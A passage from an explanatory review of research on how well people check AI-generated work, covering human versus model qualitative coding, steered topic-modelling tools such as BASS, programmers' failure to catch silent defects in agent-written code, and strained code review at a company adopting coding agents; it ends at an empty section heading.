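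Both studies used models that are now old. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on messages that educators had sent to an AI platform. Three trained coders and five models independently applied a codebook of 72 codes. The coders' choices overlapped more with one another's (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the models' (0.30). An education expert who compared the codes without knowing their source preferred the human version in only 51.5% of the cases where the expert made a clear choice, although researchers would usually take the lower overlap as a sign that the models had done worse.

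People and models were nearly tied overall, but the results varied by code. When they disagreed about "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils' levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the human uses of the code and 27% of the models'. For "Inquiry and Deep Questions", the expert endorsed 23% of the human uses and 65% of the models'. Liu and colleagues identified 15 codes that need a person and 12 on which the models did better. A reviewer who always adopted the models' choices would do worse on the first group and better on the second, at least in this one expert's judgement. Of the codes that people assigned, 32% were not assigned by any model. Some of these may have been mistakes, but a reviewer who saw only the models' codes could not have considered them.

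### Correcting errors and noticing gaps

A reviewer can be good at removing a model's errors and still fail to recover what the model left out. Many clear errors are easy to notice when comparing the model's excerpts with the transcripts. In the mental health study, 11 of GPT-4o's 417 excerpts contained only the interviewer's words, and 68 of the 251 excerpts it produced with the guide were summaries instead of quotations. Researchers in the studies by Nyaaba and colleagues and by Ngo and colleagues also caught subtler mistakes. Trained researchers can evidently remove some of a model's errors, but none of these studies measured what share they found.

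To find the 190 excerpts that the model missed, however, a reviewer would have to read all 20 interviews in full. The human coders needed about half an hour for each, or 10 hours in total. This would still save time, because the human team spent most of its time developing the codes from all 99 interviews. But a reviewer who also wanted to find the missing codes and themes would have to repeat much of that work.

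In an earlier stage of the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the four experts decided which topics they would later assign. Two worked without GPT-4's list and agreed on 27 topics. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22, mostly merged or removed its suggestions, and ended with 12. All four then drew up a final list of 20, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely. Among these were civil society advocacy, and policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it took up only a small part of the interviews. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, some of these topics might never have come up.

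With two people in each group, the difference in the number of topics could reflect personal habits. A larger experiment could add wrong codes to a model's list and delete some good ones, then count how many of the wrong codes trained researchers remove and how many of the good ones they restore. Another group could code the same interviews without the model, to show which readings neither the model nor its reviewers had considered.

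## When human steering improves topic models

An analyst who edits a model's finished list of topics may never notice what it's missing. Human steering might help, because the analyst defines the topics while the software is still sorting the documents. One experiment compared BASS, a steered tool, with three tools that found topics on their own.

### How three tools find topics

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which dates from 2003, doesn't use a language model. The analyst chooses the number of topics. The program treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. In a common version, it first assigns every word in the collection to a topic at random. It then goes through the words again and again, reassigning each one roughly according to this rule:

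chance of a topic ∝ share of the document's other words in that topic × share of that topic's words that are this word

Suppose a bill contains the word "credit", and 30% of its other words are in a tax topic and 10% in a banking topic. If "credit" makes up 1% of the tax topic's words and 4% of the banking topic's, multiplying the percentages gives 0.003 for tax and 0.004 for banking. Choosing between only those two topics, the program picks banking 57% of the time. After many passes, words that tend to occur in the same documents end up in the same topic. The program then lists each topic's most probable words, and the analyst has to work out what they have in common.

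*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to write topics in plain English. The model starts with a couple of example topics and reads a sample of the documents one at a time, either matching each one to an existing topic or adding a new topic with a one-sentence description. The software then merges near-duplicates and drops rare topics. Finally, a model assigns documents to the remaining topics and supports each assignment with a quotation, which gives a reviewer the start of an audit trail.

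*Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLooM, which looks for more specific ideas. A language model condenses the documents, the software groups similar extracts, and the model writes a concept for each group, with a question for deciding what belongs in it. The model then scores every document from 0 to 1 against each question. For a set of misogynistic posts, an older method produced the topic "women, power, female", while LLooM produced "Dismissal of women's concerns", with a question about whether a post dismisses women's fears or experiences.

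Analysts can steer both of the newer tools, by editing TopicGPT's topics or giving LLooM a subject to focus on. In the experiment, however, both ran without this help.

### How BASS works

BASS starts with no topics on the screen. The user builds them up by labelling documents:

1. A classifier, which is a program that learns to predict labels from examples, picks a document.
2. A language model summarises the document and proposes three labels.
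3. The user accepts one of them, revises it, or rejects them all and writes another.
4. The classifier learns from the user's choice and picks another document.
5. After about 50 documents, the classifier has enough examples to label the rest of the collection.

Choosing documents in this way is called active learning. The aim is to spend the user's time on the documents from which the classifier will learn most. BASS builds on a method that Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the TENOR of Labeling*, used without labels from a language model. It measures the classifier's uncertainty about a document by its entropy:

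entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here *p* is the probability the classifier gives to each possible label. If it gives two labels 50% each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives them 95% and 5%, the entropy is 0.20, and a person's label would probably improve the classifier less. To score each document, the method multiplies its entropy by the share of the document that belongs to its main topic. It then finds the topic with the highest typical score and picks the highest-scoring document in that topic. Users therefore see several documents on one subject before moving to another.

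BASS's classifier uses the topics that LDA has found, along with the words in each document. Any advantage over LDA could therefore come from the user's judgement, the language model's suggestions, or the classifier's use of labelled examples.

### The experiment with 120 people

Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) tested their own tool, BASS, against LDA, TopicGPT and LLooM in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*. They recruited 120 people online and assigned 15 to each tool on each of two collections. One contained summaries of US congressional bills. The other contained 2,000 summaries that a language model wrote for the study, describing imaginary science-fiction stories about contact with a non-human intelligence.

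Participants answered questions about the collection from their own knowledge, then answered them again after exploring it with their tool. A typical question was "What do policies about land use and wildlife have in common?", and a good answer had to draw on more than one bill.

The researchers also used three scores to compare each tool's grouping of the documents with a reference grouping. One of them, the adjusted Rand index, is based on the share of document pairs that both groupings keep together or both separate. The index corrects this share for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa.

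Suppose the reference grouping puts documents A, B and C in one category and D, E and F in another, while a tool groups A with B and puts the other four together. The two groupings agree on 10 of the 15 document pairs, or 67%. Chance alone would produce about 51% agreement, so the index is (0.667 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or about 0.32. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

| Collection | Measure | LDA | TopicGPT | LLooM | BASS |
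| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bills | Adjusted Rand index | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Bills | Purity | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Bills | Normalised mutual information | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Bills | Number of topics | 65 | 73 | 44 | 46 (average) |
| Fiction | Adjusted Rand index | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Fiction | Purity | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | Normalised mutual information | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
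| Fiction | Number of topics | 65 | 4 | 269 | 53 (average) |

Purity measures how little each group mixes documents from different reference categories. It favours small groups, since a tool that put every document in its own group would score a perfect 1. Normalised mutual information measures how much about a document's reference category can be inferred from its group, or vice versa.

BASS did best on the bills by two of the three measures, but LDA's groups were purer. On the fiction, BASS and LDA tied on the adjusted Rand index, and each led on one of the other measures. The fiction scores may mean less because the story prompts combined two themes, and the adjusted Rand index needs each document to belong to one group.

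### Whether users gave better answers

A grouping can match official categories without helping anyone understand the documents, so the participants' answers are probably better evidence. Li and colleagues assessed the answers in two ways and got different results.

Software scored each answer by converting it into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measuring how close it was to a reference answer and to other participants' answers. Scores generally improved after people used a tool, but the tools differed significantly only in closeness to the reference answer on the fiction. The improvement may not be due to the topics, because everyone also had a search bar the second time and no group had only the search bar.

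Human judges preferred the answers from people who had used BASS. Three judges compared pairs of answers without knowing which tool had produced them, using scoring guidelines that rewarded conclusions drawn from several documents. Their agreement was fairly high (0.73 for the bills and 0.76 for the fiction on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance). The researchers then used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each tool a strength so that:

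chance that A's answer beats B's = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A tool with a strength of 3 would beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. BASS had the highest strength on both collections. On the bills, all the tools that used a language model beat LDA. On the fiction, TopicGPT did badly, having produced only one broad topic, "Science and Technology", and three subtopics.

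The judges' preferences seem more informative than the automatic scores, which copying can raise. On the bills, 13% of TopicGPT users, 7% of BASS users and 5% of LLooM users repeated topic descriptions word for word. If several people copy the same description, their answers look consistent, but the judges were instructed to give such answers a low mark. Still, each tool had only 15 users per collection, so a few unusually good writers could have affected the ranking.

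Users' satisfaction did not always match the judges' preferences. BASS users were the most satisfied and confident on the bills, but LLooM users were the most satisfied and confident on the fiction, even though the judges preferred BASS users' answers there.

### When approval adds information

BASS users approved the suggested topics 93% of the time on the bills and 62% of the time on the fiction. Someone labeling 50 documents at those rates would change or reject the suggestions for about 3 or 4 bills, or 19 stories. Yet BASS had a large lead on the adjusted Rand index for the bills, where people changed the least, and only tied with LDA on the fiction, where they changed far more.

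The lead on the bills may therefore come more from the classifier than from the users' corrections. Li and colleagues could have tested this by adding a version of BASS that automatically accepted the model's first suggestion for each document. If that version had also scored about 0.45, the users' work would have added little to the grouping of the bills.

Approving a label can still add information, because the user has to choose from three. Suppose the model proposes "Environment", "Water quality" and "Public health" for a bill on river pollution. An analyst studying river regulation might choose "Water quality" and use it again for similar bills, which would help the classifier keep them together. A user who always clicked the first label would have the same approval rate but wouldn't contribute this judgement.

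The difference between the two collections probably reflects what the model already knew. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to guess the topics of congressional bills without showing it any, almost all of the 20 it listed matched the official categories. For the fiction, at most two of its guesses resembled the real themes. Steering probably helps most when the collection is unfamiliar to the model or the analyst wants unusual categories. For well-known categories, Li and colleagues think unsupervised tools can save users much of the effort.

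The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that the suggestions were right, because seeing them may have anchored users' judgments. Testing for this would require another group to label the same documents without suggestions, as in the experiments on qualitative coding.

### Starting from a finished list

In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, two of the four policy experts started from a finished list of topics that GPT-4 had produced with a modified version of TopicGPT. They ended with 12 topics in total, compared with 27 for the pair who worked without the list, but the experts' individual lists were closer in length than those totals suggest.

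The two experts without the list found 14 and 21 topics, eight of them shared, and kept all 27. The two with the list found 14 and 12, six of them shared, so keeping everything would have given them 20. More than half of the gap between the pairs' final totals therefore arose when the second pair combined their topics. This could reflect anchoring on GPT-4's list or just a preference for fewer topics.

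GPT-4 missed some prominent topics. Civil society advocacy, for example, covered 16.4% of the four interviews the experts used to draw up their topics, though only 5.1% of the next four. The experts who had the list questioned its broad labels at first but became more comfortable with them as they worked. Their growing comfort may have been reasonable, because many of the labels matched their own thoughts, but it also made them less likely to look for a sixth or seventh missing topic.

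BASS does not show a complete list of topics at the start, and its users read documents as they create topics, which could make gaps easier to notice. But BASS also shows its suggestions before the user has written a label, so users could anchor on a suggestion at each document. Neither experiment directly compares this approach with showing a complete list first.

### The cost of steering and when to stop

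BASS users complained about the effort, even on the bills. They had to read more documents than users of the other tools did, and they didn't know when they had labelled enough, because BASS has no stopping rule.

For a collection of 10,000 documents, Li and colleagues estimate these costs:

| Tool | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LDA | 5 minutes | Free |
| LLooM | 30 minutes | $40 |
| TopicGPT | 9 hours | $65 |
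| BASS | About 1 hour | $30 |

The figure for BASS includes $20 for an hour of the user's time. An experienced policy analyst would usually cost more, and at $60 an hour BASS would cost $70, making it the most expensive of the four. However, the estimates for the other tools leave out the time spent interpreting their topics, which can be considerable for LDA's lists of words.

For TopicGPT, Pham and colleagues suggest users can stop generating topics after, say, 200 documents in a row produce no new ones. That would be far too many for someone who reads 50 in an hour. A BASS user could instead label 30 randomly chosen documents without seeing the classifier's predictions, then stop if enough of the predictions were right. The documents should be random because active learning picks difficult ones. Thirty would give only a rough estimate of accuracy, since 27 correct predictions would be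 compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 98%.

Such a check also depends on the user labelling consistently. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), which examines evaluative language, found agreement too low for either human or machine labels to train a reliable classifier. If an analyst can't apply a category consistently to 50 documents, BASS will extend the inconsistency to the other 9,950.

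### Using a model to check the topics

Language models might also reduce the work by judging whether topics make sense. The usual automatic measure, coherence, scores how often a topic's main words occur together, but it is a poor guide to how useful people find a topic. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, developed a test closer to what analysts do. An annotator reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic and names the topic. They then rate how well seven other documents fit that name and rank them. If the ratings follow the topic model's estimates of which documents belong to the topic, the topic is probably good.

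Crowdworkers did this for 48 topics from LDA and two newer methods, using Wikipedia articles and congressional bills. On the Wikipedia articles, their judgements matched LDA's estimates better than either newer method's. The researchers gave the same task to six language models. Five had a 52% to 57% chance of rating individual documents at least as well as a randomly chosen crowdworker on the Wikipedia articles, and a 61% to 67% chance on the bills. The sixth, the smallest Llama model, did much worse.

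The results were weaker for judging whole topics. The correlation between the models' rankings of topics from best to worst and people's rankings was generally below 0.5, though individual crowdworkers often did no better. The coherence score's correlation with people's rankings was near zero or slightly negative.

A good model could therefore replace one crowdworker in this test, but using several people shows where they disagree about what a topic means. A topic they disagree about is often too broad or mixes several subjects. Hoyle and colleagues also did not test topics from TopicGPT, LLooM or BASS, or use experts with their own research question. A topic about import duties on chemicals might easily pass the test and still be useless to someone studying land use.

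Li and colleagues suggest a compromise in which software groups the documents, a language model names the topics, and a separate check flags doubtful ones for a person to correct. PROXANN might help with the flagging. The person would have less to read but would again be reviewing a list a model wrote, and the check can't flag a topic that is missing from that list.

### Steering in newer tools

With some tools from 2026, analysts state their purpose before the tool produces any topics. *Perspectives* (2026) describes a digital humanities tool whose users choose the angle from which it groups documents, then refine the groups. *Human-Centric Topic Modeling with Goal-Prompted Contrastive Learning and Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a topic model that takes a written goal as input. The paper also proposes measuring how many topics are relevant to the goal and how much of the goal they cover.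 These measures address a weakness of scores based on a single official grouping.

Stating a goal first should reduce the number of irrelevant topics, but it could also hide unexpected ones. An analyst who asked only about economic policy in the Indian interviews might never have found the topics of policing and surveillance. Analysts may therefore need to read part of the collection before they do some of the steering.

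People can also take over in the middle of the process. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) used LLooM to study system prompts, the standing instructions developers give chatbots. LLooM's default settings produced groups that were either too noisy or too broad. The researchers gave it three starting subjects, obtained 240 concepts, and sorted these into seven topics by hand. They then used LLooM to score the whole collection against those topics. The model did the repetitive work before and after this step, while people decided which distinctions mattered. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the seven topics were better than those a newer model would have chosen alone.

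## Whether programmers find errors in generated code

In experiments, programmers often accept faulty code because it runs and passes its tests, even though being able to run code should make its errors easier to find than errors in topics or themes.

### Early evidence from security

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, five programming tasks that involved security. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, and 14 worked without it. The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks, but on average rated its answers as more secure on all five. In one task, participants wrote a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. With the assistant, 36% wrote code that would let an attacker type a database command in place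 of a name, compared with 7% without it. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, the effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Later work has cast doubt on the claim that assistants make code less secure, but programmers still overrate the security of what they produce. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to do one Java task with GitHub Copilot, which ran on GPT-4o, and a different one without it. They told the developers that security would count. On the harder task, connecting a program to a user's Gmail account, 20 of the 22 developers who used Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 who didn't. Copilot made no significant difference to security, and nobody's code was fully secure with or without it. Yet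 only 3 of the 44 developers said their code was insecure after using Copilot, and only 8 said so after working without it.

Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. The researchers later reopened 38 of the conversations and asked it to improve the code's security. It fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol, but only 42% of the cases in which the program didn't check that it had reached the right server. Asking for a security review is evidently worthwhile, but a developer who relied on Copilot's answer would have missed three flaws in the Gmail login that it didn't mention.

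### An experiment with silent defects

Insecure code often works correctly until someone attacks it, so the flaw is a silent defect. Other silent defects cause wrong answers only for inputs that nobody has tested.

The interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues suggested why people might miss errors. Some users said they checked less once the AI had done well a few times. One began paying attention again after finding that the AI had cited an article that didn't exist. A silent defect gives no such warning, so the researchers designed an experiment to compare the two situations.

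Thirty-six people, from beginners to advanced Python programmers, each wrote six short functions with a coding agent. Each participant received correct code for two of the functions, a silent defect for two and a visible failure for two. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Their code had to pass automatic checks before they could move on, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

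The visible failures failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants readily identified these failures, though the paper gives no repair rate. The silent defects passed the checks, and participants repaired 28 out of 71 (39%). The rate varied greatly from task to task:

| Task | Silent defect | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |
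| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put waitlist requests in order | Uses a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

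With so much variation, the 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. If all six had been like the one in the first row, the figure would have been much lower.

### A worked example

The function below is a simplified, single-room version of the first task. It takes a list of classes, each with a start and end time, and should merge those that overlap but keep back-to-back classes separate.

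```python
def merge_slots(slots):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(slots):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], max(merged[-1][1], end))
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

The function sorts the classes by start time and compares each one with the last entry in its results. If the class starts before that entry ends, the function extends the entry. Otherwise it adds a new entry.

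A programmer might test it with classes from 9 to 11, 10 to 12 and 14 to 15:

```python
assert merge_slots([(9, 11), (10, 12), (14, 15)]) == [(9, 12), (14, 15)]
```

The test passes and runs every line of the function, so a tool that measures test coverage would report 100%.

If one class runs from 9 to 10 and the next from 10 to 11, the correct result is `[(9, 10), (10, 11)]`, but the function returns `[(9, 11)]`. The `<=` in the fourth line should be `<`. The two symbols give different results only when one class starts just as another ends, and the test contains no such pair. Many textbook versions of this exercise count intervals that touch as overlapping, so the faulty line may look familiar to an experienced programmer.

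### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three levels of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running their own examples.
- Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

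Participants did much better on the first two than on the third. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory checks, but most of it didn't lead to a repair:

| How far the participant got | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but produced no evidence of the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but misread it | 5 |
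| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed it another way | 2 |

Generic checks were the most common problem. A participant might rerun the example in the instructions or ask the agent to check its work, without saying what might be wrong. In the class-times task, rerunning an example with no back-to-back classes would give the right answer every time, even if the code handled back-to-back classes incorrectly.

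Other participants thought about what could go wrong, but their tests missed the error. In the task about members' charges, the function had to handle both cancellations and refunds. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible but couldn't reveal that the function ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero.

In five cases participants saw the evidence but misread it. Someone who runs the function on two back-to-back classes and sees a single entry from 9 to 11 may think the output is right, particularly if they haven't reread the requirements.

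Participants produced revealing evidence in 35 of 71 cases, recognised the defect in 30 of those 35, and fixed it in 26 of those 30:

chance of repair after a relevant test = 35/71 × 30/35 × 26/30 = 26/71 ≈ 37%

Participants repaired two more defects in other ways, which brings the total to 39%. Even if they had understood and acted on all the evidence they produced, they would have repaired only 37 of the 71 defects (52%), so choosing what to test was a larger problem than understanding and acting on the results.

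Some participants left that choice to the agent. One asked it to generate tests and then ran them. This can work, but if the agent has misunderstood a requirement, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

### Confidence, time and experience

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to repair a silent defect. Ratings of thoroughness were a little more useful. Sixteen people repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they repaired. But people who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than people who gave low ones, so a manager couldn't use the ratings to compare programmers.

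Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so five more minutes of checking might not have revealed the other defects. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished successful from unsuccessful checking.

Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

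Participants improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks were better targeted. Feedback may have helped, but since every participant received it, practice could also explain the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

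### What developers say they check

Developers at work can do more than inspect finished code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

| When | What developers do |
| --- | --- |
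| Before giving the agent a task | Write standing instructions and forbid certain actions, such as deleting files |
| While planning | Agree on an approach with the agent and divide the work into small pieces |
| While the agent works | Watch its actions and interrupt if necessary |
| Afterwards | Read the changes, run tests and ask for corrections |

Much of this is steering, which might prevent some silent defects. A developer who tells the agent during planning that back-to-back classes must stay separate is less likely to get the wrong comparison. But developers didn't always know in advance how much detail an agent needed, and some requirements seemed too obvious to mention.

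The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They discussed reviewing its work afterwards more than any other kind of oversight, and how closely they reviewed it depended on the project. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. Another, who was building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild".

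Reading code that someone else has written is slow, and each correction can mean reading it all again. The developers therefore relied on four rules of thumb:

- If the plan is good, the code probably follows it. This saves time, but a plan to merge overlapping classes can be perfectly sound while the code contains the wrong symbol.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct. By definition, this rule fails for every silent defect.
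- A quick look will reveal problems. One developer looked over the names and inputs of the functions and asked whether each was necessary, which could catch a superfluous function but not the error in `merge_slots`.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent in unfamiliar territory. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and they "looked legit".

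Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the answers are right, but weaker evidence if the prompt left out a detail both agents needed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary compromises rather than laziness. That seems fair for a prototype, where an unnoticed defect may do very little harm. The interviews can't show how many defects developers miss when they follow the rules, because the researchers didn't watch them work or examine their code. The developers were also heavy users at well-resourced firms and mostly gave their agents small tasks.

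### Reviewing tests instead of code

One developer in these interviews argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. This could save a lot of reading, since tests are usually shorter than the code they check, but it would require people to recognise a bad test.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can tell correct generated assertions from incorrect ones. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, short functions with assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both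 cases.

One function returned the elements that two lists had in common, without repeats. An incorrect assertion required the output to keep any repeats from the first list, so it would have failed on the function's correct output. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion identified it as incorrect.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 assertions, of which 100 are wrong, and programmers judge them with the same accuracy. They will approve 666 correct assertions and 51 wrong ones, and reject 234 correct assertions and 49 wrong ones. About 7% of the approved assertions will be wrong, compared with 10% before the review, but the programmers will have rejected nearly five correct assertions for every wrong one.

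Explanations in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions made people less accurate than complete explanations did, and more confident than they were with no explanation. A programmer who reads the comment first may check whether it makes sense and not notice that the code does something else.

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experienced programmers judged assertions better. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional software engineers, also found that experience did not reliably predict how well participants handled security while coding with AI. The advantage of advanced programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues may therefore not extend to other kinds of checking, or it may be partly due to the small size of the groups.

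### From planted defects to a developer's own code

Several features of the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues probably made silent defects easier to find than they would be at work. The functions were short, and participants had a complete list of requirements. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and some participants began to suspect traps after seeing their first results. A developer whose agent makes such a mistake once in 50 functions has much less reason to look for one. Requirements at work are often unwritten, and a fault may appear only when a new function interacts with code elsewhere in the project.

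Other features of the study probably made the defects harder to find. Participants were working on unfamiliar code that nobody would use, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant for more effort. In contrast, someone who maintains a gym's booking system knows that classes often run back to back, and customers will tell her if the timetable is wrong. Her colleagues may also review her changes if they have time.

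Planted defects may also differ from the ones that models produce on their own. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course. The researchers' software usually replaced a model's correct code with a version containing a small bug, but left the code unchanged if the student's request had already led to faulty code. Students more often edited the code directly when the bug was planted, whereas they more often reworded their request when the failure was natural. Their next attempt also succeeded more often after a planted bug.

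A planted bug is usually a small fault in an otherwise correct program, whereas a natural bug may come from a misunderstanding that affects the whole design. Experiments with planted bugs could therefore overstate how easily people repair natural ones. However, failed tests alerted the students to both kinds, so the study doesn't show which people are more likely to overlook.

Silent defects are common even when nobody plants them, at least in security. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, describes a benchmark in which attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly. The developers Mousavi and colleagues studied also left unplanted flaws in their code, and most didn't realise it. These results support the finding that people trust working code too much, but they don't show whether 39% is a realistic repair rate.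 Testing that would require current agents, larger projects and developers who know the code.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues also had no group that wrote the functions by hand. Reviewers missed most of the agent's silent defects, but the experiment doesn't show whether the finished code was worse than it would have been without the agent. For example, a programmer who missed the agent's mistake of merging back-to-back classes might have made the same mistake herself.

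## Whether code review keeps pace with generated code

In most software companies, a programmer submits her change as a pull request, which is a proposal to alter the shared code, and a colleague normally reviews it before anyone merges it. The colleague might catch a silent defect that she missed in her own checks. But coding agents have greatly increased the number of pull requests, and reviewers have limited time.

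### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and put no limit on their use. The study analysed company records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

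Output approached the target only in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests that month, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

The increase alone doesn't show that AI caused it, because the target, better models and other changes could have affected everyone at once. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then allowed for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 28 after adopting Claude Code, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22:

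estimated effect = (28 / 20) / (22 / 20) = 1.40 / 1.10 ≈ 1.27

With this method, the estimated increase from AI is 27%, not 40%. That estimate is right only if the developer's output would have grown as her colleagues' did had she not used AI. Adopters' output had been flat before they started using AI, which supports that assumption. But a developer who made other changes to how she worked in the month she adopted AI would still distort the result.

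The researchers estimate that a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Part of the later rise may reflect reverse causation, since productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted AI, give average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

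The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the additional code was.

An earlier trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. It tested tools from early 2025, so its result may not hold for current ones. The type of code may also explain some of the difference, because the developers in the trial worked on mature projects. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separate collections of code) created since 2022. The estimated increase in older repositories was 12%, which was statistically uncertain.

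### What happened to human review

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

People also wrote comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

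| Human review | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Approval without a written comment | 50 | 146 |
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold, and the number approved without comment nearly tripled. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

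A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing to criticise. But the changes had grown, which makes the pattern more worrying.

Reviewers did not get through the remaining work faster. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Among all pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting more changes bypass human review. Late in the period, it also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

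### What flat revert rates can show

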